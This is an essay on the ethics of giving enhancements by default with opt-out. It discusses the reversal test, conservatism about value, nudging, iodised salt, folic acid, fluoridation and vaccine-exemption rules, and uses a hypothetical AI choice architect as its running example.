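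Staying with a default is stronger evidence of approval when a person has noticed the choice and has a lot at stake. Someone who firmly believes that people should grow old and die will probably put up with a tedious form to avoid the ageing treatment. After a year on the tablet, people also know what they are accepting when they take another dose. Everyone who receives the irreversible edit has to keep it, so its retention rate is no evidence of approval. If a person keeps any of the three because she trusts the AI, her choice is evidence of that trust, but she might not approve of the treatment if she examined it herself.

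### Would people be better off enhanced?

Bostrom and Ord suspect that many people who deny this have *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. They propose a **reversal test** for detecting it:

1. Find someone who thinks that increasing some quantity, such as human intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her whether decreasing it would also have bad consequences.
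3. If she says yes, she must believe that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.
4. Few possible levels are local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. She therefore needs to explain why it is.
5. If she can't, there is reason to suspect her of status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord consider several explanations she might offer. She might say evolution has already found the best level, but what helped people reproduce in the Pleistocene is a poor guide to what makes life go well now. She might point to the cost of rewriting school courses for cleverer pupils, but society would pay that once and the benefits would last. If she says the consequences are uncertain, they reply that some of the surprises could be good. She might also think morality concerns only people who will exist whatever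 we do. That view could count against creating cleverer people, but hardly against making existing people a little cleverer.

Their **double reversal test** uses a story to weigh such costs and risks together. A poison that will cause mild brain damage enters the water supply. Everyone takes a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to the water to stop this. Letting the poison disappear has the same outcome as if people had taken the therapy when the water was clean. Someone who approves of the therapy in the story and rejects the extra poison therefore has a strong reason to think the therapy would have been good without any poison.

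The story shows that "status quo" can mean either the present level of something or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. With ageing, the two always differ, because an untreated body keeps changing. Leaving people as they are could therefore favour either default. Bostrom and Ord also apply their tests to lifespan. They think the US President's Council on Bioethics, which worried about much longer lives but said it had no wish for shorter ones, owed readers an argument that the present span is about right. They also ask whether people whose slower ageing had been offsetting an environmental hazard would take up heavy smoking when the hazard disappeared, to return to their old lifespans.

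These tests strongly challenge someone who thinks the tablet would do harm, since she is unlikely to want a slightly worse memory either. They are less decisive for a very large edit, or for an ageing treatment that added centuries to life. Bostrom and Ord concede that the verdict is less definite for a large change, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than they suppose, and that the people it challenges can meet the burden of proof in another way.

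The bigger limitation for defaults is that both tests concern only consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether other moral constraints apply, and the poison story doesn't settle whether doctors could give the therapy to someone who hadn't replied. But the idea of reversal can also be applied to the default itself. Suppose that for generations clinics had treated everyone who didn't refuse. A person who objects to opt-out because silence is not consent would want to change that arrangement too, so status quo bias does not explain her objection.

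### In defence of what already exists

Some philosophers think it can be reasonable to prefer the way things already are. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2012), G. A. Cohen held that it would be wrong to destroy a valuable thing merely to replace it with something slightly more valuable. If a museum burned a good painting to make room for a slightly better one, it would lose something that comparing the two paintings' value leaves out.

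In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. If rationality depends only on a person's own attitudes, he says, there is no plausible way to condemn her for preferring what she has. If it depends on objective reasons, Cohen's kind of conservatism might give her a reason for that preference. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), he compares three ways to justify preserving existing things and favours "object-affecting" conservatism, which is related to the view that morality concerns effects on particular people.

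*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, makes the obvious objection that such conservatism is just status quo bias presented as a theory. That is a reason for suspicion, though a bias can lead people to a true belief. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) gives conservatives a possible reply by basing the case for preserving a thing on its particular qualities. A critic of the edit would then have to say what in her present way of thinking deserves to be kept. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) suggests a less demanding defense, that the bias itself probably has some lasting adaptive value. But a tendency that was useful on average is weak evidence about a treatment that none of our ancestors encountered.

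Conservatism of Cohen's kind gives little reason to refuse the tablet, which adds to a person's memory and replaces nothing, but more reason to refuse the edit, which replaces one way of thinking with another. Bostrom and Ord accept that a radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, but they note that children change profoundly as they grow up and nobody thinks this is bad for them. Conservatism seems to favour the ageing treatment, because existing people are valuable and ageing destroys them. Cohen would reject the consolation that new people will replace them. A conservative could answer that the succession of generations is itself worth preserving, but she would then have to weigh it against the lives of the people who make it up.

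### A proposal to nudge people towards enhancement

In *Ethical Transhumanism*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, Robinson (2021) argues for nudging people towards enhancement. Transhumanism is the project of using technology to extend human life and improve human capacities. Governments and health bodies would design the nudges, and Robinson compares this to existing public health programmes, which need widespread cooperation but should respect autonomy. She says nudges have improved results in organ donation, infant vaccination and campaigns against drink-driving. She thinks they could do the same for enhancement by helping people overcome status quo bias and fear of new technology without forcing anyone.

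Robinson is right that persuasion is better than compulsion, but her examples only partly support an opt-out default. Organ donation uses the bodies of the dead, while the tablet changes the living. Vaccination and sober driving protect other people, whereas someone who declines the tablet mostly affects herself. An opt-out default can also work because people are inattentive, unlike a campaign against drink-driving, which works by getting their attention.

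That difference causes trouble for Robinson's own reasoning. She reports critics' fear that people enhanced without their consent would feel uneasy about their altered capacities, and her remedy is to engage the public early and encourage people to reflect on their choices. But an opt-out default would enhance the very people who had not engaged or reflected. She also treats favourable public feeling as an important measure of success, while recommending that governments influence it. If a government or an AI has helped to produce the approval, that approval is weaker evidence that the policy is good. (Whether such influence is manipulative is a separate question.)

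Doherty (2023), in *The Hermeneutics of Nudging*, is more cautious about combining nudges with transhumanism. He warns that nudging everyone towards an ideal body could deepen the stigma of disability. It might also miss what a person needs, which could be counselling or a change of habits. A well-informed AI might avoid misjudging her needs, but Doherty adds that a nudge may deprive her of the chance to work out for herself what she values. This objection is serious for a default she never notices, but much weaker for a nudge that gets her to think about the treatment before deciding. That kind of nudge is the easiest part of Robinson's proposal to defend.

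## What do fluoride, folic acid and iodised salt show?

Iodised salt, folic acid in flour and fluoride in tap water already alter the bodies of whole populations without individual consent. All three probably prevent some harm, and iodine seems to have raised the intelligence of a large part of the American population. But some are much easier to refuse than others. A shopper can buy salt without iodine, but a household can hardly get tap water without fluoride where it is added to the supply. Fluoridation is therefore close to compulsory, even though no law obliges anyone to drink the water.

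### Iodised salt

The thyroid gland uses iodine to make hormones that a foetus needs for normal brain growth. If a pregnant woman gets too little iodine, her child's mental development suffers, and extra iodine later can't repair the damage. Before the 1920s, people's intake depended mostly on the soil and water where they lived. Glaciers had stripped iodine from the soil in places like Michigan, according to the Irish news site The Journal. Goitre, a swelling of the thyroid, was common there.

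The Morton Salt Company began selling iodised salt across the United States in 1924. Its use spread so quickly that economists can compare people born just before and just after its arrival, in places where iodine had been scarce and in places where it had not. *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2017) makes this comparison using military records. Medical examinations from the First World War showed where goitre was common. In the Second World War the army tended to send recruits with higher test scores to the air forces, so the share of recruits sent there is a rough measure of ability for each place and year of birth.

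Feyrer and his co-authors estimate that iodised salt raised IQ by about one standard deviation, or 15 points, in the most iodine-deficient quarter of the population. Even if nobody else gained, that would raise the national average by almost 4 points. They think it could account for about a decade's worth of the Flynn effect, the long rise in American IQ scores.

A gain of 15 points is very large for a change in table salt, and it was measured indirectly, by converting postings to the air forces into IQ points. Later work supports the direction of the result. *When It Rains It Pours*, by Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, compared people whose mothers could buy iodised salt during pregnancy with slightly older people, across states with more and less iodine deficiency. It found that access to iodine raised income by 11 percent and the share of people in the labour force by 0.68 percentage points.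 Young women accounted for most of these gains. Income depends on much besides intelligence, so the gains don't confirm the figure of 15 points, but they would be hard to explain if iodine had made no difference.

Iodised salt also killed people. Feyrer and colleagues found a large increase in deaths from thyroid disease after its adoption, mostly among older people in places that had been short of iodine. A thyroid that has adapted to decades of shortage can produce too much hormone when iodine suddenly arrives, which strains the heart. The gains in intelligence went to children who had not yet been born, so most of the people who died did not benefit, and someone who looked only at average IQ would have missed the deaths.

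Anyone who wanted to avoid iodised salt could buy plain salt, and American shops still sell both. Many other countries have since made iodisation compulsory, which gives their shoppers less choice.

### Folic acid in flour

Folic acid is the synthetic form of vitamin B9, which cells need to make DNA and so to divide. In an embryo, the neural tube develops into the brain and spinal cord, and it should close within about four weeks of conception. If it fails to close, the baby may have spina bifida, in which part of the spine is open, or anencephaly, in which most of the brain is missing. Getting enough folic acid makes these defects less likely.

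The best evidence that folic acid prevents neural tube defects comes from a trial that Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1991. The researchers recruited 1,817 women who had already had an affected pregnancy and randomly assigned them to take folic acid, a mixture of other vitamins, both or neither. They learned the outcome of 1,195 pregnancies. There were 6 neural tube defects among women who took folic acid and 21 among women who did not, a reduction of 72 percent. The other vitamins made no clear difference.

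The women in the trial were at unusually high risk and took 4 milligrams a day, far more than anyone gets from bread. Evidence on ordinary women and lower doses comes from countries that have added folic acid to flour. In Canada, De Wals and colleagues (2007) found that the rate of neural tube defects fell by 46 percent, from 1.58 to 0.86 per thousand births. Ana Chioveanu, an obstetrician interviewed by the Romanian news site a1.ro for *Ce se întâmplă de fapt în organismul tău dacă mănânci pâine* (2026), cites a recent meta-analysis of 14 studies and more than 33 million people that associated compulsory fortification with a reduction in risk of up to 44 percent. These studies did not randomly assign countries to fortify, so other changes may explain part of the fall, but the MRC trial gives good reason to think that folic acid explains much of it.

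Britain expects a smaller effect. The UK government's *Birth defects prevented by fortifying flour with folic acid* (2024) projects that fortification will prevent around 200 cases a year, or 20 percent of the total. The rule applies from 13 December 2026 and requires 0.25 milligrams of folic acid per 100 grams of non-wholemeal wheat flour, according to a1.ro's *Marea Britanie introduce o nouă regulă pentru făină, din decembrie 2026*. Wholemeal flour and flour from small mills are exempt, and producers must list folic acid among the ingredients. People can avoid it by reading labels and buying wholemeal bread, though this is harder in restaurants and a sacrifice for anyone who dislikes wholemeal bread.

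The oldest worry about folic acid fortification is that it can hide a lack of vitamin B12. Someone short of B12, most often an older person, may become anaemic, which prompts a doctor to investigate. Folic acid can correct the anaemia while the lack of B12 continues to damage the patient's nerves. Doctors have mostly seen this in people taking several milligrams of folic acid a day. At the British level of fortification, a person would have to eat 400 grams of fortified flour to get one milligram, although supplements and fortified cereals could add to the total.

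The other disputed harms also come from high doses. a1.ro describes a trial in which heart patients who took large amounts of folic acid and other vitamins were more likely to have their arteries narrow again after receiving stents. In another trial, people with a history of bowel polyps who took one milligram of folic acid a day had more advanced growths. Neither result shows that the smaller amounts in bread cause these harms, but both are good reasons to keep monitoring.

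Some people object on principle. A petition that had 60,000 signatures when LBC's *What is folic acid and why is it being added to bread?* appeared calls it unethical to "mass medicate the entire population without their knowledge or consent" for the benefit of a minority. The government replied that fortification is a public health measure and not a medical intervention. That reply is weak, because relabelling a substance does nothing to show that people have agreed to eat it. On the other hand, the government announced the policy two years ahead and requires labels, so "without their knowledge" is an exaggeration. (Proposals to put moral enhancement secretly into the water supply would deserve the phrase.)

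The petition is right that most people who eat the bread will gain little from it. The government could have given a better answer than it did by pointing out that asking first often fails. The National Health Service advises women to start taking folic acid about three months before they get pregnant, but around half of British pregnancies are unplanned. By the time a woman knows she needs it, the neural tube may already have failed to close, and the child who will live with the result can't choose at all. With the memory tablet, by contrast, an AI could safely wait for an answer.

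### Fluoride in tap water

Bacteria in the mouth turn sugar into acid, which dissolves minerals out of tooth enamel. Fluoride helps those minerals return and makes the repaired enamel more resistant to acid. American water companies have added it since 1945, and federal health officials now recommend 0.7 milligrams per litre.

The benefit of water fluoridation today looks modest. Iheozor-Ejiofor, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Water fluoridation for the prevention of dental caries*, reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. They concluded that fluoridation may lead to slightly less decay in baby teeth and slightly more children with no decay. They also think the benefit may have shrunk since manufacturers began adding fluoride to toothpaste. IAOMT, which campaigns against fluoridation, emphasises one number from the review in *fluoridation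 is mostly ineffective*, a gain of about a quarter of a baby tooth per child. The number is accurate, but it is based on few recent studies, and their results are compatible with no benefit or with one about twice as large.

An average may also understate how much some children gain from fluoride. In Juneau, Alaska, dentists did more cavity procedures after the city stopped adding fluoride, especially on children born afterwards, according to research cited in KPCW's *A year after Utah's fluoride ban* (2026). Defenders of fluoridation in Kentucky argue that it matters most to poor families who rarely see a dentist. That is plausible, since their children have less other protection, but one city's records aren't enough to establish it.

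Too much fluoride while teeth are forming causes dental fluorosis, which discolours the enamel and in bad cases pits it. A more serious question is whether fluoride lowers children's intelligence. In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, concluded with moderate confidence that exposure to water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. The recommended American level is less than half that, at 0.7 milligrams, and the programme didn't have enough evidence to say whether that amount affects IQ.

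Taylor and colleagues (2025), who worked on that review, later pooled 74 studies from several countries. They found lower IQ at higher exposures, but no clear association in studies of water containing less than 1.5 milligrams per litre. They judged 52 of the studies to have a high risk of bias. A study published in late 2025 found that children who drank water with fluoride at levels common in the United States did better on cognitive tests than children whose water had none, according to Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky House committee approves another effort to make water fluoridation optional* (2026). This result makes a large loss of IQ at American levels less likely, but it does not show that fluoride makes children cleverer, because towns that fluoridate may differ from other towns in ways that affect schooling.

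### The court case and the federal review

In September 2024, federal judge Edward Chen nevertheless ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre poses an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ in children, serious enough to require action. Food & Water Watch and other campaigners had brought the case against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Chen did not claim to be certain that fluoridation at this level does harm. Regulators usually want a wide margin between the dose people receive and the lowest dose known to be harmful, because some people consume more than others or are more sensitive, and Chen thought the margin for fluoride was too small.

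Legal Newsline's *SF fed judge overstepped in ordering EPA to review fluoride water limits* reports that the judge relied partly on an estimate that a child loses one IQ point for every 0.28 milligrams of fluoride per litre of the mother's urine. The typical level in pregnant American women is around 0.8 milligrams per litre, so if the estimate is right and holds at low doses, a typical child would lose almost 3 points. Taylor and colleagues' pooled estimate was less than half as large, at 1.63 points for each milligram per litre. Fluoride in urine also comes from toothpaste, tea and other sources, so ending fluoridation would not bring the level to zero.

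In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out Chen's decision on procedural grounds. Both sides had asked him to rule on the evidence from the first trial, but he waited a year and a half for the toxicology review and held a second trial. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* explains that the appeals court did not decide whether fluoridated water is dangerous. The court told Chen to decide again using only the first trial's record, which would exclude the review that prompted much of the dispute. The campaigners have asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to *Appeals Court Was Wrong to Throw Out Landmark Water Fluoridation Ruling*, a sympathetic account by tdefender.

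EPA is meanwhile doing its own review of fluoride, several years ahead of the usual timetable. EPA (2026) announced on 3 August that it had published its method for the review. WaterWorld's *EPA advances expedited fluoride health assessment under Safe Drinking Water Act* reports that the review will look for the doses at which fluoride affects children's brains and causes fluorosis. EPA must still release a draft for public comment and expert review before publishing a final assessment. The result could lead EPA to change the legal limit, now 4 milligrams per litre, but state and local governments would still decide whether to add fluoride.

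### Packets and pipes

| | Iodised salt (US) | Folic acid in flour (UK) | Fluoride in tap water (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | About 15 IQ points in the most deficient quarter | About 200 fewer neural tube defects a year, as projected | Slightly less decay in baby teeth |
| Main uncertainty or harm | Indirect measure of IQ; deaths among older people | Possible delay in diagnosing B12 deficiency | Possible loss of IQ, clearest above 1.5 mg per litre |
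| How to avoid it | Buy plain salt | Buy exempt flour and read labels | Filter all drinking water or buy bottled |
| Who decided | A company, then individual shoppers | National government | State and local governments |

An additive's safety doesn't determine how easy it is to avoid. Iodised salt caused deaths but was easy to avoid. Fluoride at the recommended level has no proven effect on intelligence, but a person who doesn't want it has to work to avoid it every day. An ordinary jug filter removes little fluoride. A reverse-osmosis filter, which pushes water through a very fine membrane, removes most of it but costs money to buy and maintain. Bottled water is heavy and costs more than tap water. Neither a home filter nor bottled water keeps fluoride out of the soup at a restaurant or the drinking fountain at a child's school.

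A default with opt-out becomes something close to a mandate when the treatment travels through a shared supply, even if nobody uses coercion. A shop can stock two kinds of salt because each customer takes home a separate packet, but everyone on a water main receives the same mixture. The town has to choose one concentration for everyone, so a resident who objects can only try to persuade the others, pay to treat her own water or move. If an AI put the memory tablet's active ingredient into tap water, people would be formally free to refuse it, but few could do so in practice.

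Avoiding fluoride is also harder than getting it. Someone who wants fluoride in a town without it can buy toothpaste, but someone who wants to avoid it in a fluoridated town has to replace her water. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, made roughly this argument when his state banned fluoridation in 2025. Inside the Magic's *Governor Ron DeSantis Signs New Law Banning Water Mineral at Disney World* (2025) reports him saying that there are other ways to get fluoride, but that adding it to the water supply takes away "a choice of someone who may not want" it. He is right that it takes away a choice, but small children don't buy their own toothpaste, and those whose parents neglect their teeth most need fluoridated water.

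Local control doesn't restore individual choice either. Kentucky's House voted 67 to 29 in February 2026 to let each water system decide whether to add fluoride. According to WKMS's *Kentucky bill to make water fluoridation optional* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Mark Hart, wanted "the people drinking the water" to decide, while his opponent Rachel Roarx wanted to leave the decision to the state health department, which has medical expertise. Neither plan lets each person decide for herself. A local vote gives her a slightly larger say, but if she loses, she still gets the water the majority chose.

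### From preventing disease to improving people

Iodine comes closest to an enhancement, since it raised intelligence. But it did so by ending a shortage, and a woman who already gets enough would not have a cleverer baby if she took more. The permanent edit is supposed to improve the reasoning of people who have no deficiency, and iodised salt can't show that this is possible or wise. It lends some support to Bostrom and Ord's suspicion of the status quo, because in a district where everyone was short of iodine, reduced ability must have seemed normal, and people had no reason to think their children could do much better.

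Iodised salt gave people in Michigan an amount of iodine that people near the sea had eaten for generations. Fluoride occurs naturally in water, in some places at well above 0.7 milligrams per litre, and people get B9 from leafy vegetables. Researchers could therefore learn something about each substance from populations that already consumed it. Nobody has lived with the permanent edit or the ageing treatment, so the first people to receive either by default would also be its test subjects. Assuming the treatments are safe removes this worry from the argument, but a real architect would have to address it.

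The benefits of folic acid and iodised salt also go largely to children in the womb, who cannot ask for them. This makes it easier to justify altering the diets of adults who gain nothing. But the tablet and the ageing treatment mainly benefit the adults who take them.

### When people stop trusting the default

Governments introduced compulsory flour fortification and most fluoridation, and voters can replace governments. American shoppers had a different check on iodised salt, because those who distrusted Morton could buy plain salt. People have used the political check against fluoridation. In 2025, Utah became the first state to ban fluoridation, and Florida followed within months. By May 2026, similar bills were pending in ten more states, according to the National Law Review, although legislators in Maine, New Hampshire, Montana and North Dakota had rejected bans.

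Campaigners on the winning side of those two bans still see the contest as unequal. In *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down*, published in the conservative magazine *The New American*, Terrell (2026) complains that well-organised dental and public health groups have weakened or killed much of the legislation. Supporters of fluoridation would call that ordinary lobbying. Either way, legislators were able to remove, within a single session, a measure that most American health authorities had endorsed for decades.

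It is less clear that new evidence caused the change. Utah's lawmakers cited research on high doses, but also said residents should be able to choose. MS NOW's *Scientists say fluoride in public water is good. Utah just banned it* blames misinformation and a loss of trust in scientists since the Covid pandemic. That is a commentator's judgement, and it would not explain why many western European countries never adopted fluoridation. But it fits the speed of the change, since the benefits and risks of fluoride did not alter much between 2019 and 2025.

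The consequences will take longer to appear than the laws took to pass. About 43 percent of Utah's residents lost fluoridated water when the state's ban took effect in May 2025. James Bekker, a children's dentist in the state, told KPCW that he expects to see effects on teeth in five to seven years. Voters may have to judge the ban before anyone can measure those effects, and a child whose adult teeth come in with weaker enamel can't regrow them. A campaign to restore fluoride has begun teaching schoolchildren about brushing and handing out toothbrushes. Health officials could have done more of this while the water was still helping to protect teeth.

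Bekker has also noticed that some patients now refuse fluoride varnish, an optional coating that dentists paint onto the teeth. It was supposed to be one of the alternatives to treating everyone's water. He thinks worry about fluoride has put these patients off. If people came to distrust an AI because it had given them the memory tablet by default, many might refuse the ageing treatment even if the AI only offered it.

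## How hard may it be to opt out?

Refusing an enhancement should take no more effort than asking for one would. Vaccine rules are the main precedent for making refusal harder than that. American states that require a counselling session or a visit to the health department before a parent can refuse have had fewer refusals, at least for a while. But the states justify these requirements mainly by the risk that an unvaccinated child will infect other people, and declining an enhancement or ageing treatment carries no such risk.

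### Friction and sludge

Friction is the time, effort, expense or discomfort that opting out requires. Some friction comes from giving people information they can use to decide. A surgeon who makes a patient listen to the risks delays her, but she may learn something that changes her mind. A clinic that accepts refusals only by registered post delays people without informing them.

Sunstein calls obstructive friction "sludge", a term he has defined in two ways. In *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019), he used it for friction that reduces access to important licences, programmes and benefits. In *Sludge Audits* (2020), he used it for "excessive or unjustified frictions". Under the later definition, a choice architect has to work out whether a hurdle is justified before calling it sludge. Sunstein accepts that friction can be useful, for example in protecting privacy or reserving benefits for the people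 who most need them, but he thinks these defences usually look better in principle than in practice.

One way to tell whether a hurdle informs people or only deters them is to check whether those who already know the facts can skip it. Suppose a clinic requires a half-hour talk before anyone can refuse a memory tablet. If the talk is meant to inform, the clinic should excuse a pharmacologist, or anyone who passes a short quiz. If they still have to attend, the talk is probably meant to discourage them from refusing.

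### What states ask of parents who refuse

American states require children to have certain vaccinations before they start school, and let some parents claim an exemption. This is not quite a default, because parents have to do one or the other, and the school may turn away a child whose parents do neither. The state decides how much work an exemption takes. Where a signature is enough, claiming an exemption can be less work than getting the child vaccinated, and some busy parents sign even though they have no objection to vaccines.

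Every US state grants medical exemptions from vaccination requirements. *Geographic disparities and predictors of vaccination exemptions in Florida* reports that 44 also allow religious exemptions and 15 allow philosophical ones. A few, including California and New York, accept only medical reasons. Some states require only a signed form, while others require a notarised statement or proof that the parent has had counselling.

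In 2006 the epidemiologist Saad Omer and his colleagues rated how easily each US state granted non-medical exemptions from school vaccine requirements, then compared exemption rates and whooping cough cases between easy and hard states. In the easy states, the exemption rate rose from 1.26 percent in 1991 to 2.51 percent in 2004, while states with harder procedures had no significant increase. Whooping cough was about 50 percent more common in the easy states. But a state where many people dislike vaccines will probably also elect politicians who make exemptions easy, so changes within a single state are more informative about the effect of the rules.

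Washington State used to exempt any child from required vaccines if a parent signed a form. From 2011, the parent also needed a clinician's signature confirming that the two had discussed the benefits and risks of vaccination. The clinician could not veto the exemption, and members of churches that reject medical treatment did not need the signature. Omer and colleagues (2018) compared the years before and after the change and estimated that the rule cut the exemption rate by 40 percent, or 2.9 percentage points. Exempt children also became less geographically clustered, which matters because outbreaks start in clusters. Coverage rose for every required vaccine except hepatitis B.

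**Michigan** went further in 2015 by requiring parents who wanted a non-medical vaccine waiver to attend an education session in person at the county health department, instead of signing a form at school. *Evaluating Michigan's Administrative Rule Change on Nonmedical Vaccine Exemptions* (Masters et al., 2021) found that waivers for kindergartners fell by about a third in the first year, but had risen again by about a quarter by 2018. Perhaps parents who would have signed for convenience stopped immediately, while the number of committed refusers kept growing.

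California abolished non-medical exemptions from school vaccine requirements from the 2016 school year. Pingali and colleagues (2019) found that the share of kindergartners who were behind on their vaccinations fell from 9.8 percent in 2013 to 4.9 percent in 2017. Not all of this fall can be attributed to the new law, because California had also introduced a counselling rule in 2014 and then pressed schools to stop admitting children on a promise to catch up later.

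Some Californian parents avoided the requirement through medical exemptions. Delamater, Leslie and Yang (2017) reported that these tripled in the law's first year, from 0.17 to 0.51 percent of kindergartners, with the largest increases where personal exemptions had been most common. The law had given doctors wide discretion, and the state later began to review their exemptions. Parents could also teach their children at home, where the requirement did not apply. The shift was bigger in Vermont, which ended philosophical exemptions in 2016 but kept religious ones. Williams and colleagues (2019) reported that religious exemptions there rose from about 0.5 to 3.7 percent of kindergartners. Many of these families probably switched exemptions without any change in their religious beliefs.

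Removing one way to opt out does not always lead people to use another. New York ended non-medical exemptions from school vaccine requirements in 2019, and *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* found that medical exemptions, at 0.2 percent of pupils in public schools and 0.3 percent in private ones, fell slightly afterwards.

The fall in vaccine exemptions in Washington and Michigan doesn't show whether counselling changes parents' minds or only takes up their time. Both states introduced the information and the inconvenience together, so either could have caused the fall. Michigan could test this by offering some parents the same session by video at home. Mark Navin and Mark Largent, who compared exemption policies in 2017, defended inconvenience as a policy in its own right because it discourages casual refusal while leaving determined parents a way out. That is a reasonable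 position on measles, but it doesn't justify the inconvenience as a way to inform parents.

### Exemptions since the pandemic

The share of kindergartners with a vaccine exemption rose from 2.5 percent in 2018–19 to 3.6 percent in 2024–25, according to *Non-medical exemptions and state-level variation in kindergarten MMR vaccination coverage*, and more than 90 percent of exemptions were non-medical. CBS News' *School vaccination rates inch down again to record low* puts the share for 2025–26 at 4.2 percent, or about 155,000 children, with increases in 41 states.

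More than 5 percent of kindergartners have vaccine exemptions in 24 states, according to KSL's *US kindergarten vaccine coverage falls, CDC says*. To prevent measles outbreaks, at least 95 percent of people need two doses of the vaccine. If most of those exemptions cover measles, these states can't reach that level among kindergartners even if every other child is vaccinated. By mid-August 2026, the United States had confirmed 2,566 measles infections, its highest count in more than 35 years.

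Some states have made it easier to opt out of vaccination. Texas used to mail its exemption form to parents who requested it in writing, but since September 2025 it has let them download it. Stein (2026) reports in *Vaccination rates fall as more parents opt out* that in August 2026 President Trump told the Justice Department to press states to make opting out easier. But exemptions rose in far more states than had relaxed their rules, so easier forms can't explain most of the increase. Growing distrust of vaccines is a better explanation, and a tedious form doesn't reduce that distrust.

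### When a routine vaccine becomes an individual decision

A routine recommendation works more like an ordinary default than a school requirement does. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends a vaccine for every child, clinic software alerts staff when it is due and a nurse can give it under a standing order, but the parents can still say no.

The federal government tried to change this for several vaccines. By January 2026 it had moved six, including those against hepatitis B, influenza and rotavirus, into a category called shared clinical decision-making, in which parents and a clinician decide case by case, according to KFF's *The New Federal Vaccine Schedule for Children*. In *Quiet Dismantling* (2026), the physician Jake Scott describes this as a shift in the default from "vaccinate" to "discuss". He thinks the shift makes sense when the benefit varies from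 person to person, as with the HPV vaccine for adults over 26, but not for vaccines that clearly benefit nearly every child.

Officials said "shared decision making" for childhood vaccines would restore trust. It sounds like active choice, but it makes vaccination harder for parents who want it, while refusing takes no effort. KIOS's *Here's how 'shared decision making' for childhood vaccines could limit access* (2026) lists likely obstacles: clinics delete the automatic alerts, nurses lose their standing orders, and parents may owe a fee for the extra conversation.

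A federal judge blocked the new vaccine schedule on 16 March 2026, partly because the CDC had bypassed its usual advisory committee. He also set aside the committee's December 2025 vote to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine at birth when the mother tests negative. The government did not appeal those parts of the ruling, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026), though in August Trump signed an order calling for a schedule of 11 immunisations.

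The best data on uptake are for that hepatitis B dose. *Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccination Falls to 65.6% in US Infants* (Hillenbrand, 2026) reports that, in records of 1.3 million births, the share of babies vaccinated within a day fell from 80.6 percent in 2020 to 69.0 percent in 2025 and 65.6 percent in the first half of 2026. The decline began in mid-2023, more than two years before the committee's vote. *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling* (Masters, 2026) links it to vaccine hesitancy. CIDRAP's *Birth-dose hepatitis B vaccination rates plunged more than 10 percentage points* describes another study, of 12.4 million newborns, which used records that stop in September 2025 and still found a drop of more than 10 percentage points in two years.

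The vote may have affected a smaller group, babies whose mothers were known to be infected. HealthDay's *Fewer Newborns Are Getting The Hepatitis B Shot At Birth* (2026) reports that coverage among these babies held at 97 to 98 percent through 2025 and then dropped to 93.9 percent. The committee had not changed its advice for them, and they face a 90 percent risk of lifelong infection if they catch the virus and get no prompt protection. Confusion about the new advice could explain the drop, though half a year of data isn't enough to prove it.

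Most of the decline therefore happened while vaccination was still the default and nobody had touched the opt-out procedure.

### Harm to others

John Stuart Mill argued that the only good reason to coerce a competent adult is to prevent harm to other people. Measles vaccination fits that principle well. A baby too young for the vaccine depends on the people around him being immune, and his parents can't do much else to protect him. If requiring a notary's stamp to opt out leads a few indifferent families to vaccinate, the added protection for such babies could easily outweigh the nuisance.

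Some vaccine requirements can't be justified by harm to others. Schools require the tetanus vaccine, for example, even though tetanus does not spread from person to person. There the state is protecting children from their parents' decisions, whereas the three test cases concern adults deciding for themselves.

A woman who declines the memory tablet may forget her colleagues' birthdays, but that harm is too small to justify making her see a notary to opt out. Refusing the edit may deprive others of some useful discoveries, but withholding a benefit is different from doing harm. Few people think the state should obstruct those who decline to study medicine, even though they might have helped others as doctors.

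The ageing treatment is a slightly harder case, because a man who refuses it will probably need care in old age, and other people may have to pay for that care. But if this justified making refusal difficult, it would also justify obstructing anyone who takes up motorcycling. It is also unclear which choice costs others more, since a man who never ages may draw on public services for centuries.

### Persson and Savulescu's case for compulsory moral enhancement

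The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the most ambitious attempt to extend the argument from harm. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) they reason roughly as follows:

1. It is easier to do great harm than great good, and technology keeps increasing the harm that a few people can do.
2. Making people cleverer would speed up science, and so put weapons capable of killing millions within more people's reach.
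3. Human morality evolved in small groups. People care about those close to them, but much less about strangers or the distant future.
4. Moral education has improved people too slowly to keep up with the danger.
5. If scientists can develop safe treatments that make people more altruistic and more concerned with justice, everyone should have to take them.

Persson and Savulescu argue that safe moral enhancements should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need them are the least likely to volunteer. Fluoride is an odd comparison, since it protects the drinker's own teeth. Vaccination would have been a better one because it also protects other people.

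In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012), Persson and Savulescu imagine a supremely intelligent computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a person's intention only when they are about to do something gravely wrong, such as murder. They think people would lose little of value, because the machine would not affect anyone who never forms such an intention.

John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that there is no virtue in doing what one must, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would remove the freedom that gives good conduct its value. Persson and Savulescu have a good answer, at least for the drugs. Some people are naturally kind and find cruelty almost unthinkable, and nobody regards them as less free. The answer works less well for the God Machine, which changes a person's intention after it has formed.

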